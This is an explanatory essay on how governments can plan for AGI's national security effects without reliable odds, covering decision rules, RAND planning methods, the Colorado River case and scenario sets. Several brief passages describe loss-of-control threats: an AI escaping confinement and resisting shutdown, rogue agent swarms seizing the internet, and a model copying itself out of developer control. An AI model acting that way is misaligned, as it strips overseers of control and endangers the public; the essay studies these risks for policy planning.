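# Planning for AGI's national security impacts under deep uncertainty

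## Why can governments not simply plan for the most likely future?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Security officials care about it because a machine that could do most mental work could also search an enemy's networks for weaknesses or help to design weapons. Planners normally choose a base case, the future they think most likely, and build the budget and strategy around it. This works well enough when a wrong guess does little harm and leaves time to correct it, but a wrong guess about AGI could do great harm and might not leave that time. More fundamentally, the people who would have to name the most likely future do not agree on what AGI is, let alone when it will come or what it will do.

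### What counts as AGI

The definition above is a working one, and the same machine can count as AGI under one definition but not another. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a US policy research organisation, use much the same wording in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, but call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable".

The term "AGI" is part of the trouble because it mixes breadth with skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one thing, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were barely articulate but could be asked for almost anything. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), George Musser explains this distinction and speaks to researchers who draw opposite conclusions from it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks breadth is enough, so he dates AGI to those early models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, would not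 call a system AGI until it learns better than people do after reading far less.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to settle what counts as AGI by measurement. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard, gives AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, and combines the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. A system must reach the human level across the whole range of abilities, so one with enormous knowledge but poor long-term memory fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports this pattern in the systems of 2024 and 2025 and concludes that the systems tested do not pass. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not general and that the measure should be how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

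In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Huang had made the same claim earlier in the year, using a modest standard. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* recounts that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that looser definitions of AGI spread as commercial and strategic incentives grew, and that these definitions leave out the term's original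 meaning of flexibility in new situations.

It is easier to establish what the systems can do than what to call them. By December 2026 AI could work on mathematics at the research frontier. In September OpenAI announced an internal model's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, though outside mathematicians had not yet examined the proof. According to The Hornet, a business column, Astra could also find unknown software flaws and break into well-protected systems unaided, which led OpenAI to give it the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Abilities were still uneven. AGI Society lists Astra at 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer.

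It is sensible for security planners to watch what AI systems can do rather than whether they are called AGI, but the label still matters in a crisis. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports on a September 2025 roundtable in Washington with about 80 people from government, industry and research institutions. Participants wanted planners to look for operational thresholds, such as the ability to automate research and development or to work without supervision over long periods. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a crisis exercise in which players advised the US president after an American company claimed to have reached AGI. The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how each of them defined AGI.

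### Five problems that pull against each other

Mitre and Predd described AGI's dangers for national security in a February 2025 paper, and a month later Mitre presented them to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) began by asking what the government would do if a leading lab announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He then described five problems.

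AGI might suddenly produce a decisive new weapon. Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to strike back. Whoever had it first would hold a large but perhaps brief advantage.

AGI might also shift power between states less dramatically, as armed forces adopt it at scale and old balances change, such as those between hiding and finding or between massed and precise forces. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.

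A third problem is that AGI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step and putting it in context. Mitre concedes that building such a weapon takes much more than knowing how, but he adds that advances in related technologies are lowering the practical barriers and that AI agents may do some of the tasks themselves.

An AI system might also act on its own. A system with advanced programming skills might escape the computers its developers meant to confine it to, pursue aims nobody intended, and in the extreme case resist attempts to switch it off.

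The last problem, instability, could arise before AGI exists. If governments believe that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate, they will see a rival's progress as a threat, and that belief can start a conflict just as easily if it is mistaken. Planners therefore have to consider what other governments believe as well as what AI systems can do.

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave in June 2025, reports his warning that progress on one of these problems could make another worse. In the Two Moonshots exercise, for example, players first learned that China's leadership had committed $200 billion to reaching AGI within twelve months. Those who feared falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, and the ideas discussed included more capital, looser energy rules and access to classified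 data for AI companies. Such steps address the danger that a rival gets the decisive weapon first. But Predd and colleagues note that options favouring American AI development could also undermine stability between the two countries in a crisis, because a rival that sees a crash programme has reason to think its own time is running out. Players who worried more about the technology's safety leaned towards an understanding with China that would give up some of the American lead, and so accepted a greater risk that China would get the weapon first.

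A government that plans for one future is therefore choosing which of the five problems to take most seriously. If the main danger is decisive weapons, speed matters most. If the main danger is the slow shift in power, spending money on getting AI into ordinary military units does more good than spending it on being first. If the main danger is uncontrolled systems, speed may be harmful.

### Why the odds are missing

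People usually make choices about an unknown future by weighing the odds. An insurer does not know which houses will burn down this year, but it can estimate how many will from decades of claims and set its prices accordingly. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty like this and used "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

Governments planning for AGI face deep uncertainty, which means that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Disagreement matters as much as ignorance, because two officials may accept the same forecast and still want opposite policies if one is more afraid of Chinese dominance and the other of an uncontrollable AGI. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes debates over AGI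 strategy as polarised, and a better forecast would probably not change that by itself.

Governments cannot simply plan for the most likely future mainly because of four unknowns. The first is how soon AGI will arrive. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested AGI could come within this decade, while sceptics expect it in ten to twenty years and others find the idea too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' sustained attention. Forecasts in this field have a poor record, although many experts have kept shortening theirs.

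It is just as unclear how easily others can copy a breakthrough. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman observe that people who prioritize frontier research assume breakthroughs will build on each other and be hard to replicate, while people who prefer to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Each side's strategy wastes resources if its assumption is wrong.

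Rivals' aims are hard to determine. American companies talk about breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. For that reason, participants in the Washington roundtable warned against treating the competition as a simple race. But leading Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI, and a government's published strategy may not reveal what it would do if a rival seemed close to AGI.

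The people who build AI systems disagree about how controllable they are. The Hornet reported that, in the weeks around Astra's release, an alignment lead at Anthropic, another leading AI company, put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10%. It also reported that the company's chief executive warned that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months. These are the judgements of well-placed people rather than frequencies like the insurer's, because such events have not happened often enough to count.

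A base case can cover only a small part of the possibilities, even when the planner knows the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four unknowns has two possible outcomes, that the planner is 70% sure of the likelier one each time, and that the four are independent. The chance that all four guesses are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The base case is still the most likely of the sixteen possible futures, since the next most likely have a chance of about 10% each, but some other future will occur about three times in four. If the unknowns are linked, the 24% figure changes, and it can rise to at most 70%, when the four guesses are always all right or all wrong together. Under deep uncertainty, the planner does not have the 70% estimates to begin with, and formal decision rules address how to choose without them.

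Less likely futures may also be the ones where preparation matters most. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney compares this to buying a fire extinguisher, which people do without expecting their house to burn down. The comparison makes the case look a little stronger than it is, because an extinguisher is cheap and everybody knows what a fire looks like. Preparing for AGI can be expensive, and a government that tried to prepare equally for every future would not prepare very well for any of them.

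### Shocks that leaders half foresaw

Even a good forecast may not produce a good plan. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, *Foreign Affairs*, July 2025) describes three shocks that overturned American presidents' plans. The attacks of September 11, 2001 reversed George W. Bush's intention to reduce commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow, which would have let it concentrate on China. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could see many of the underlying forces in advance, but mostly did not plan for the most difficult forms those forces might take, and had to rework their strategies in a hurry.

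A weakness of the argument is that Chorev and Predd chose their three cases because the shock came. They leave out the threatening trends that came to nothing, on which a more anxious government would have wasted effort. The cases also do not prove that a plan would have helped. They do support the narrower claim needed here, that a government can be right about a trend and still be unprepared for the shock.

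Predd and other colleagues take this idea further in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on another RAND exercise. They judge that the effects of AGI are potentially so large, and their form so uncertain, that Washington is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. More probably, policy will "evolve through crises" and particular incidents that demand a response. They conclude that governments should do contingency planning so that they have more to respond with when a crisis comes. Chatham House, a British policy institute, offers some historical support, noting that crises seldom produce new governance mechanisms and more often activate existing ones through rapid policy changes. Officials in a crisis are therefore likely to use whatever they have already prepared.

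The claim is a judgement about how governments behave, and it would be a poor excuse for delay. Some crises might leave governments with few options afterwards. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercise thought that rogue AI agents might be nearly impossible to stop once they had spread widely, so governments would have to prepare for such a case beforehand. In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists found that the US government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for the systemic risks of future AI. Mitre had asked the Senate subcommittee for such plans, naming a loss of control and a Chinese technological surprise as two events to plan for.

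Four tools let a government prepare without knowing which future is coming. A no-regret move is an action whose benefits at least equal its costs in every future that planners consider. Broadly useful capabilities are those a government would need in many different crises, such as the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. A break-glass playbook is a plan, written and rehearsed before an emergency, that sets out who decides, under what authority, and what they do first. An indicator is an observable sign whose changes show which future is arriving or whether a strategy's assumptions still hold.

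## How can a government choose when nobody can give the odds?

All four tools cost money, and a government that has them still needs an overall strategy. Planners usually compare strategies by expected value. They list the futures that might come, give each one a probability, score how well a strategy would do in each, and average the scores so that likelier futures count for more. The expected value of a strategy s is

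EV(s) = Σ p(f) × V(s, f)

where p(f) is the probability of future f, V(s, f) is the strategy's score in that future, and Σ means adding up over all the futures. The planner chooses the strategy with the highest total. Nobody can do this sum without p(f), and under deep uncertainty p(f) is missing.

### A worked example

Suppose a government has three strategies. It can race to build AGI first, adopt existing AI widely across its armed forces and agencies, or hedge by doing some of each. Suppose also that only three futures are possible. AI may progress quickly, reach a plateau, or spread so rapidly that rivals and criminals soon have whatever the leading companies have. The scores below are imaginary, and higher is better. The figures in brackets are regrets, explained after the table.

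| Strategy | Fast progress | Plateau | Rapid spread | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80 (0) | 30 (60) | 20 (40) | 60 |
| Adopt widely | 20 (60) | 90 (0) | 40 (20) | 60 |
| Hedge | 60 (20) | 70 (20) | 60 (0) | 20 |

An official who gives fast progress a 50% chance, a plateau 30% and rapid spread 20% gets expected values of 53 for "race", 45 for "adopt widely" and 63 for "hedge", and so prefers "hedge". A more sceptical colleague, who gives fast progress 20%, a plateau 70% and rapid spread 10%, gets 39, 71 and 67, and so prefers "adopt widely". Both calculations are correct, and the officials disagree only about the odds.

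The statistician Leonard Savage described a rule that does without the odds. It relies on regret, which is how much worse a choice does in a given future than the best available choice would have done there. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term planning, take their formula for regret from Savage. In the notation used above it is

Regret(s, f) = max V(s′, f) − V(s, f)

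where the maximum runs over all the available strategies s′. If the government races and AI then reaches a plateau, it scores 30 when adopting widely would have scored 90, so its regret is 60. Under Savage's rule, minimax regret, a planner finds the largest regret of each strategy and chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Racing or adopting widely could leave the government 60 points short of what it might have had. Hedging never leaves it more than 20 short, so by this rule it should hedge.

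Even without knowing how likely a plateau is, the government can work out how likely it would have to be before hedging became the wrong choice. Let p be the probability of a plateau, and let the other two futures share the remaining probability equally. "Adopt widely" then has an expected value of 90p + 30(1 − p), and "hedge" has 70p + 60(1 − p), so "adopt widely" is better only if p is above 60%. Similarly, if q is the probability of fast progress and the other two futures share the rest equally, "race" has an expected value of 80q + 25(1 − q) and "hedge" has 60q + 65(1 − q), so "race" is better only if q is above two-thirds.

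The equal split has a limited effect on the thresholds. The threshold for "adopt widely" ranges from one-half to two-thirds, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures, and the threshold for "race" stays the same. An official who could never defend an estimate of, say, 35% for fast progress may still be comfortable saying that the probability is below two-thirds.

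### When an extra option changes the answer

Savage offered minimax regret as a rule of thumb. Lempert and colleagues explain that he meant it for people who are vague about the probabilities but agree that at least one strategy's worst loss is acceptably small. They also relay criticisms of the rule, including that it can give far too much weight to an improbable disaster and that members of a group can steer the result by lying about how much weight they give to each future.

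Another fault appears when the list of options grows. Suppose somebody proposes a state project in which the government takes over AGI development and stakes everything on it. The project would be extremely valuable if progress were fast and worthless otherwise.

| Strategy | Fast progress | Plateau | Rapid spread | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80 (70) | 30 (60) | 20 (40) | 70 |
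| Adopt widely | 20 (130) | 90 (0) | 40 (20) | 130 |
| Hedge | 60 (90) | 70 (20) | 60 (0) | 90 |
| All-in state project | 150 (0) | 0 (90) | 0 (60) | 90 |

The new project raises the best possible score under fast progress from 80 to 150, which adds 70 to every other strategy's regret in that column. The largest regret for "hedge" is now 90, while "race" has the smallest maximum regret, at 70. A government that minimizes its largest regret would therefore switch from hedging to racing, even though none of the original scores has changed and it won't choose the new project. Decision theorists say this rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

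Part of this is defensible. Once there is a state project that could score 150, a government that hedges does give up more if progress is fast. But that would be a reason to choose the project, not "race". A government that tossed a coin between "hedge" and the state project would average 105, 35 and 30 in the three futures, compared with 80, 30 and 20 for "race". So whatever the probabilities are, at least one of those two strategies has a higher expected value than "race".

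This gives some power to whoever writes the list. An official who wants to race could put "race" ahead by adding an extravagant project with no hope of approval. Lempert and colleagues accept that judgements about robustness depend on the available alternatives. They sometimes use relative regret, which divides the shortfall by the best score in that future. On that measure "hedge" is ahead again, with a largest regret of 60% against 67% for "race". Relative regret makes the ranking harder to manipulate, but an added option can still change it. If the state project scored 200 instead of 150, "race" would win again.

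A fixed minimum avoids the problem. If the government insists on at least 50 points in every future, "hedge" is the only strategy that passes, and adding other strategies to the list can't make it fail. This test is close to what people usually mean by a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many futures though it may be the best in none. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what score is acceptable, and if they set the minimum at 65, all four strategies fail.

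Expected value does not suffer from the reversal either, but it requires odds. If the planner supplies them by treating all futures as equally likely, the answer depends on how the planner divides up the futures. With three equally likely futures, "hedge" has an expected value of 63 and the state project 50. If the planner splits fast progress into one future with America ahead and another with China ahead, and keeps the same scores, there are four equally likely futures. The project now has the higher expected value, 75 against 62.5 for "hedge", although the planner has learned nothing new about AI.

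### Looking for the futures that break a plan

Three futures are enough to explain a rule, but testing a real strategy takes far more. Lempert and colleagues use a method called robust decision making, in which computers create hundreds or thousands of futures. They demonstrated it by asking what governments should do now to keep economic growth from wrecking the environment over the twenty-first century.

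They begin by sorting the problem into four parts: the actions a government can take, the uncertainties outside its control, the measures by which different people would judge the result, and the relationships that connect these. They then put the relationships into a computer simulation with 43 adjustable inputs. Each combination of inputs produces one possible century, which they do not intend as a forecast. When in doubt, they would rather include a far-fetched future than leave it out, because people can always discard it later, whereas a plan may fail in a future that nobody included.

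The next step is to pick a promising strategy and look for futures in which it fails. The researchers started with policies that sped up the shift to cleaner technology by a fixed amount, and found that no fixed amount worked in every future. A slight speed-up, for example, did badly in many futures for anyone who cared about the environment or poorer countries. They replaced it with a policy of meeting emissions milestones, but their computer search turned up futures in which the milestones were ruinously expensive. Their third design, "Safety Valve", set a near-term emissions goal but relaxed it whenever the annual cost exceeded 1 percent of a region's GDP.

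Safety Valve fell more than 2 percent short of the best available strategy in only 51 of the 2,278 futures sampled. The researchers could have kept redesigning it, but a government eventually has to decide. They therefore identified the strategy that did best in those 51 futures and calculated how likely those futures would have to be for that strategy to be the better choice overall. Each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. Because there are so few of them, their combined probability would be a little under one in five.

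The 60% and two-thirds thresholds in the small table come from the same kind of question. Conventional analysis starts by asking experts for probabilities and ends with a best strategy. Robust decision making reverses this order, starting with the strategies and leaving the probabilities until the end, when only a few of them still matter.

The search can also show that the list of actions is too short. In the future where Safety Valve did worst, waves of epidemics killed much of the population of the poorer countries, and even the best strategy in the study gave a dismal result. The researchers suggested that public health or education policies might have helped, but their simulation was too simple to include them. The study was a demonstration, so the count of 51 is better evidence about the method than about the environment.

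### Starting from the plan's own assumptions

A planner without a simulation can start from an existing plan and look for the beliefs that could make it fail if they are wrong. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed this method at RAND for the US Army and describe it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). The Army wanted to plan up to 30 years ahead and had found that extending current trends was a poor guide.

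The planners first write down the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones. They identify which are "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would have to change a great deal if they were false, and then ask which of these could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives an example from 1987, when his team found that a proposed military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable but not certain, and the doctrine's drafters had not noticed they were relying on it. They changed the text to address the importance of keeping the lead.

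For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planners prepare signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Signposts are events or thresholds that would show the assumption weakening. For long-range weapons, the signposts included demonstrations of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth. Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true, and the main one for these weapons was to spend more on research to stay ahead of such countermeasures. Hedging actions are preparations in case the assumption fails anyway. Dewar gives the example of someone who needs an unreliable car for a dinner date. Taking the car to the garage is a shaping action, and asking in advance to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

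The "race" strategy in the worked example depends on the assumption that a breakthrough will be hard to copy. A signpost would be a rival matching the leading American model within weeks. A shaping action would be tightening security at AI companies. A hedging action would be preparing hospitals and power companies for attackers who have the same AI as everyone else.

A government cannot do everything on such a list at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest three questions for deciding what to do now: how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the response would take. If an assumption could fail within a year with little warning, and the response takes two years, waiting for the signpost would leave too little time to respond.

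There is little evidence that the method works. Its inventors acknowledge this, writing that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method and that the practical test is whether planners find it useful. Dewar recalls a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. His team pointed this out, but the downturn came before the company had fully considered the possibility. The company was less surprised than it would otherwise have been, but it was still not really prepared.

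### Deciding in advance when to switch

A government that learns from its signposts that its plan is in trouble still has to decide what to do next. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) work out the sequence of policies beforehand. Their central idea is that every policy has a tipping point, where it no longer meets its goals and the government must switch to another policy. They call the date of that point the policy's "sell-by date". The date varies across possible futures, and a rough range is enough.

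The planners first define success in measurable terms and work out where present policy would fall short. They list possible actions, estimate how long each would work in a range of futures, and discard the ineffective ones. They then join the remaining actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one stops working. The result looks like a metro map, with transfer stations where a government can switch to another action and terminals where an action stops working. In one illustration, current policy lasts four years. After that, two of the four available actions would work for a century in every future considered. A third would work for only about five more years, and the fourth would last the century unless one climate scenario came true. Finally, the planners choose a few preferred pathways, decide which developments to monitor, and set the trigger values at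 which the government must take a pre-agreed action.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the Dutch part of the Rhine delta, where success meant no floods, enough fresh water and no harm to nature for 100 years. They estimated that the current plan would meet these goals for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten. They also found that some choices rule out others. As the sea rises, the Dutch can let the level of their largest lake rise with it and build higher dikes, or hold the level down with very large pumps. Choosing the pumps would prevent them from raising the lake to store more fresh water for dry summers. The researchers simplified heavily and offered the case only as an illustration.

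The lake example shows why it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open until more is known. Economists call the value of keeping it open "option value", and the first table above sets an upper limit on it. If the government could wait to see which future occurred and then choose, it would score 80, 90 or 60. If it hedges now, it scores 60, 70 or 60. Waiting therefore gains it 20, 20 or 0 points, which are the regrets of "hedge". Whatever the odds, being able to wait is worth at most 20 points more than hedging now, so the government should not wait if the delay would lose it more than 20 points.

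In practice, waiting is worth less than this, because the government will not learn everything and some of its options may expire in the meantime. A country that waits five years to see whether AI progress is fast may no longer be able to catch up. Keeping the option to race would mean paying for some computing power, staff and research while it waits. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, come close to making option value the aim of American policy. They want the United States to give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on any path to AGI, and to leaving decision-makers with as many long-term options as possible, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slowing it down.

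### What happened on the Colorado River

The US government has used these methods for a decision that affects about 40 million people. The Colorado River supplies seven American states and part of Mexico, and the rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, compares possible replacements in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). Its earlier planning relied on estimates of how likely various shortages were. The bureau now says those estimates failed to convey the real risk and contributed to inadequate protection against a drought that began in 2000. It began learning the alternative methods from RAND in a study published in 2012.

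This time the Bureau of Reclamation gave no odds for how dry the river would become. It tested a baseline and five other sets of rules in 400 futures, from fairly wet to far drier than anything on record. The draft version defined robustness as performing acceptably well across a broad range of conditions. The bureau measured, for instance, how often Lake Powell would stay above 3,500 feet, which is ten feet above the level at which the dam can no longer generate electricity. An option's score against a fixed level does not change when somebody adds another option, so the addition cannot reverse the ranking of two existing options, as it can under minimax regret.

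No set of rules was best at everything, because water that stays in the reservoirs cannot also go to farms and cities. If the river recovers somewhat, there are several ways to balance these needs. If its average flow over the next decade is at least 15% below that of the driest ten years on record, even unprecedented cuts in deliveries may not stop the reservoirs from falling. With a single forecast, the bureau would probably have missed this risk. It could tell the states about the risk without first settling how likely such a dry decade was.

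The analysis did not produce an agreement. After about four years of talks, the seven states had still not settled on long-term rules, and the bureau gave up its aim of setting guidelines for roughly 20 years. It proposed a ten-year framework instead, with limits on how far the rules may move and new guidelines about every two years. If forecasts show Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet, officials must consult on further action. This keeps options open but postpones the hardest argument, over who gets less water. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports criticism of the January draft from specialists who thought that the cuts were too small in some scenarios and that the flow estimates did not allow for enough drying. The second criticism is serious for any method of this kind, because a plan that passes the tests may still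 fail in harsher futures that were left out.

### Where AGI strains the methods

People who argue about the Colorado may expect different amounts of snow, but they agree on how the river works. They all know that water released from Lake Powell flows down to Lake Mead. People who argue about AGI don't have that kind of agreement. Their dispute over how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, for example, calls for different simulations, because changing the numbers in one simulation would not be enough.

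Lempert and colleagues allow for this. They say analysts may need to vary the relationships in a simulation as well as its inputs, although this is harder to automate, and they asked a group of RAND experts to invent surprises that would defeat Safety Valve. Analysts could also build several rival models of AI progress and run each strategy through all of them. A strategy that collapses in even one plausible future should probably be repaired, but success in 2,000 simulated futures is much weaker evidence in its favor, because all of them come from models that somebody thought to write.

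Several writers want to apply these methods to AI policy anyway. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them, using adaptive pathways to keep the policies flexible. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies need policies that hold up in several futures because there is no agreed trajectory for AI up to 2030.

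In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies the same thinking to the safety policies of leading AI companies. These policies already contain triggers, such as a test result that obliges the company to add safeguards, but the triggers are internal and each concerns one type of danger. Mengesha finds no signposts outside the companies, and no agreed response to mixed cases such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for responding to particular events. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act. The proposal is conceptual, but it would not require an agreed model of AGI, since participants need to agree only on a list of events.

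A pathway with several switches is also of little use if the first trigger comes too late for anyone to act on it. The Dutch planners expected their current policy to last about 30 years, and they assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. In the Two Moonshots exercise, by contrast, players had to respond to a Chinese plan to reach AGI within twelve months.

The most troublesome difference is that other governments react to plans, whereas a river does not. A rival may respond to an American crash programme by speeding up, stealing the results or threatening force. The simple tables above leave this out because they assume that the government's choice does not affect which future arrives. Suppose that racing provokes theft that leads to rapid spread, while hedging would have led to a plateau. The table gives "race" a regret of 40 under rapid spread, because racing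 scores 20 there and hedging scores 60. But hedging would have scored 70 under the plateau it led to, so the real loss from racing is 50. Expected value has the same problem, since the odds would depend on the strategy.

Rivals can also tamper with the warning signs. Dewar and colleagues, writing for an army, advise planners to choose signposts that are hard to fake. That is difficult when much of the evidence about a foreign AI programme comes from people with reasons to hide or exaggerate its progress. A registry like Mengesha's could help companies and agencies in one country anticipate each other, but a hostile government has little reason to file an honest plan. Planners will have to guess its responses and include those guesses in the futures they use for testing.

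## Which futures should a plan be tested against?

The Bureau of Reclamation could produce 400 futures for the Colorado River by varying how much water reaches the reservoirs in its model. Nobody has a comparable model of AGI, so planners write a few scenarios by hand, and the scenarios they choose determine which weaknesses they can find in a plan.

### Eight worlds from three questions

The most useful set of futures for testing particular American policies comes from a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government. They define the futures by asking three questions, each with two possible answers.

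AI may reach superintelligence, meaning that it far outpaces people and can improve itself. If it doesn't, they expect it to be "bounded and jagged", brilliant at some things, such as coding, but weak at others, such as judgement. They also expect it to stop improving for a long time.

Breakthroughs are easy to copy if rivals can steal a model or train a cheaper one to imitate it (distillation). They are hard to copy if frontier AI depends on chips, data and expertise that rivals cannot get.

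Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later?

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Powerful AI spreads to almost everyone |
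| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Commercial competition, as with 5G |

### Two policies in different worlds

American export controls restrict China's access to the advanced chips needed to train and run large AI models. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as the government can enforce them, because even a narrow lead could be decisive. In World Five, the controls still help to slow China, but getting American systems into wide use matters more, so Washington must take care that its rules do not hinder sales abroad.

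In World Three, the value of export controls depends on why copying is easy. The controls can still buy time if China relies on distillation, theft or the spread of know-how, but they are essentially useless if it has developed good chips of its own. In World Seven they offer less, and in extreme cases they could do harm, because China would quickly replicate the technology anyway while the controls held back American systems in the competition for foreign users. The essay gives no explicit advice on export controls for the four worlds where China is not racing.

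The value of heavy spending on frontier AI also varies between worlds. World One might justify a new Manhattan Project. In World Two, the government could spend less urgently and slow down when safety work needed to catch up. In World Three, any lead would be short, but high spending is still needed because even a brief Chinese lead would leave the United States exposed. World Five needs steady investment below emergency levels, and in World Eight the security case for public money is much weaker.

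Easy copying also leaves investors little reason to fund a breakthrough, since competitors will soon have it too. In World Seven, private funding would therefore tend to fall short while the race with China continued, and the government might have to pay more for a shorter lead. Backing a single national champion would not help much in World Three, since others would quickly copy whatever it built.

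It is unclear which of these worlds the United States is in. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that export controls work. It cites an analysis that expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and says Chinese companies have stayed this close by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. It argues that stopping both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the American lead at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and takes this as a sign that denying China chips will not preserve it.

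A small gap fits both explanations. If distillation is the main cause, the controls are delaying China's progress, and better protection of American models would lengthen the delay. If Chinese researchers are finding their own ways to do without the chips, tighter controls will achieve less. Washington has meanwhile loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarises its researchers' case that these sales threaten a key American advantage. The researchers also want tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, which would restrict what China can produce for years.

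Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, describes two scenarios for 2028, and its choice of scenarios favours its argument. In one, America tightens its controls, stops distillation and leads. In the other, America does not act and China catches up. A fair test of the policy would need a third scenario, in which America tightens its controls and China catches up anyway.

### From eight worlds to one plan

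Sullivan and Feldman want officials to start with a base case and ask whether each major policy makes sense there. Officials would then look at the worlds where the country is most exposed, even ones they think unlikely, and find ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes. They would also identify which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong.

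Suppose officials choose World Five, where export controls make sense but a new Manhattan Project does not. Because World One is more dangerous, they might also pay for better protection against model theft and draft the emergency powers that a crash programme would need, without starting one.

It can be hard to tell whether a policy is reversible. Washington can quickly lift a ban on chip sales, but it cannot take back chips that China has already bought. However, a ban might encourage China to build a chip industry that would outlast it. Anthropic considers this a weak objection, since Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began and there is little evidence that its industry will challenge the American lead.

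Sullivan and Feldman also want the government to have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. The National Security Council would test policies against all eight. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one world to another, such as how quickly others reproduce a new capability, and update the odds of each world.

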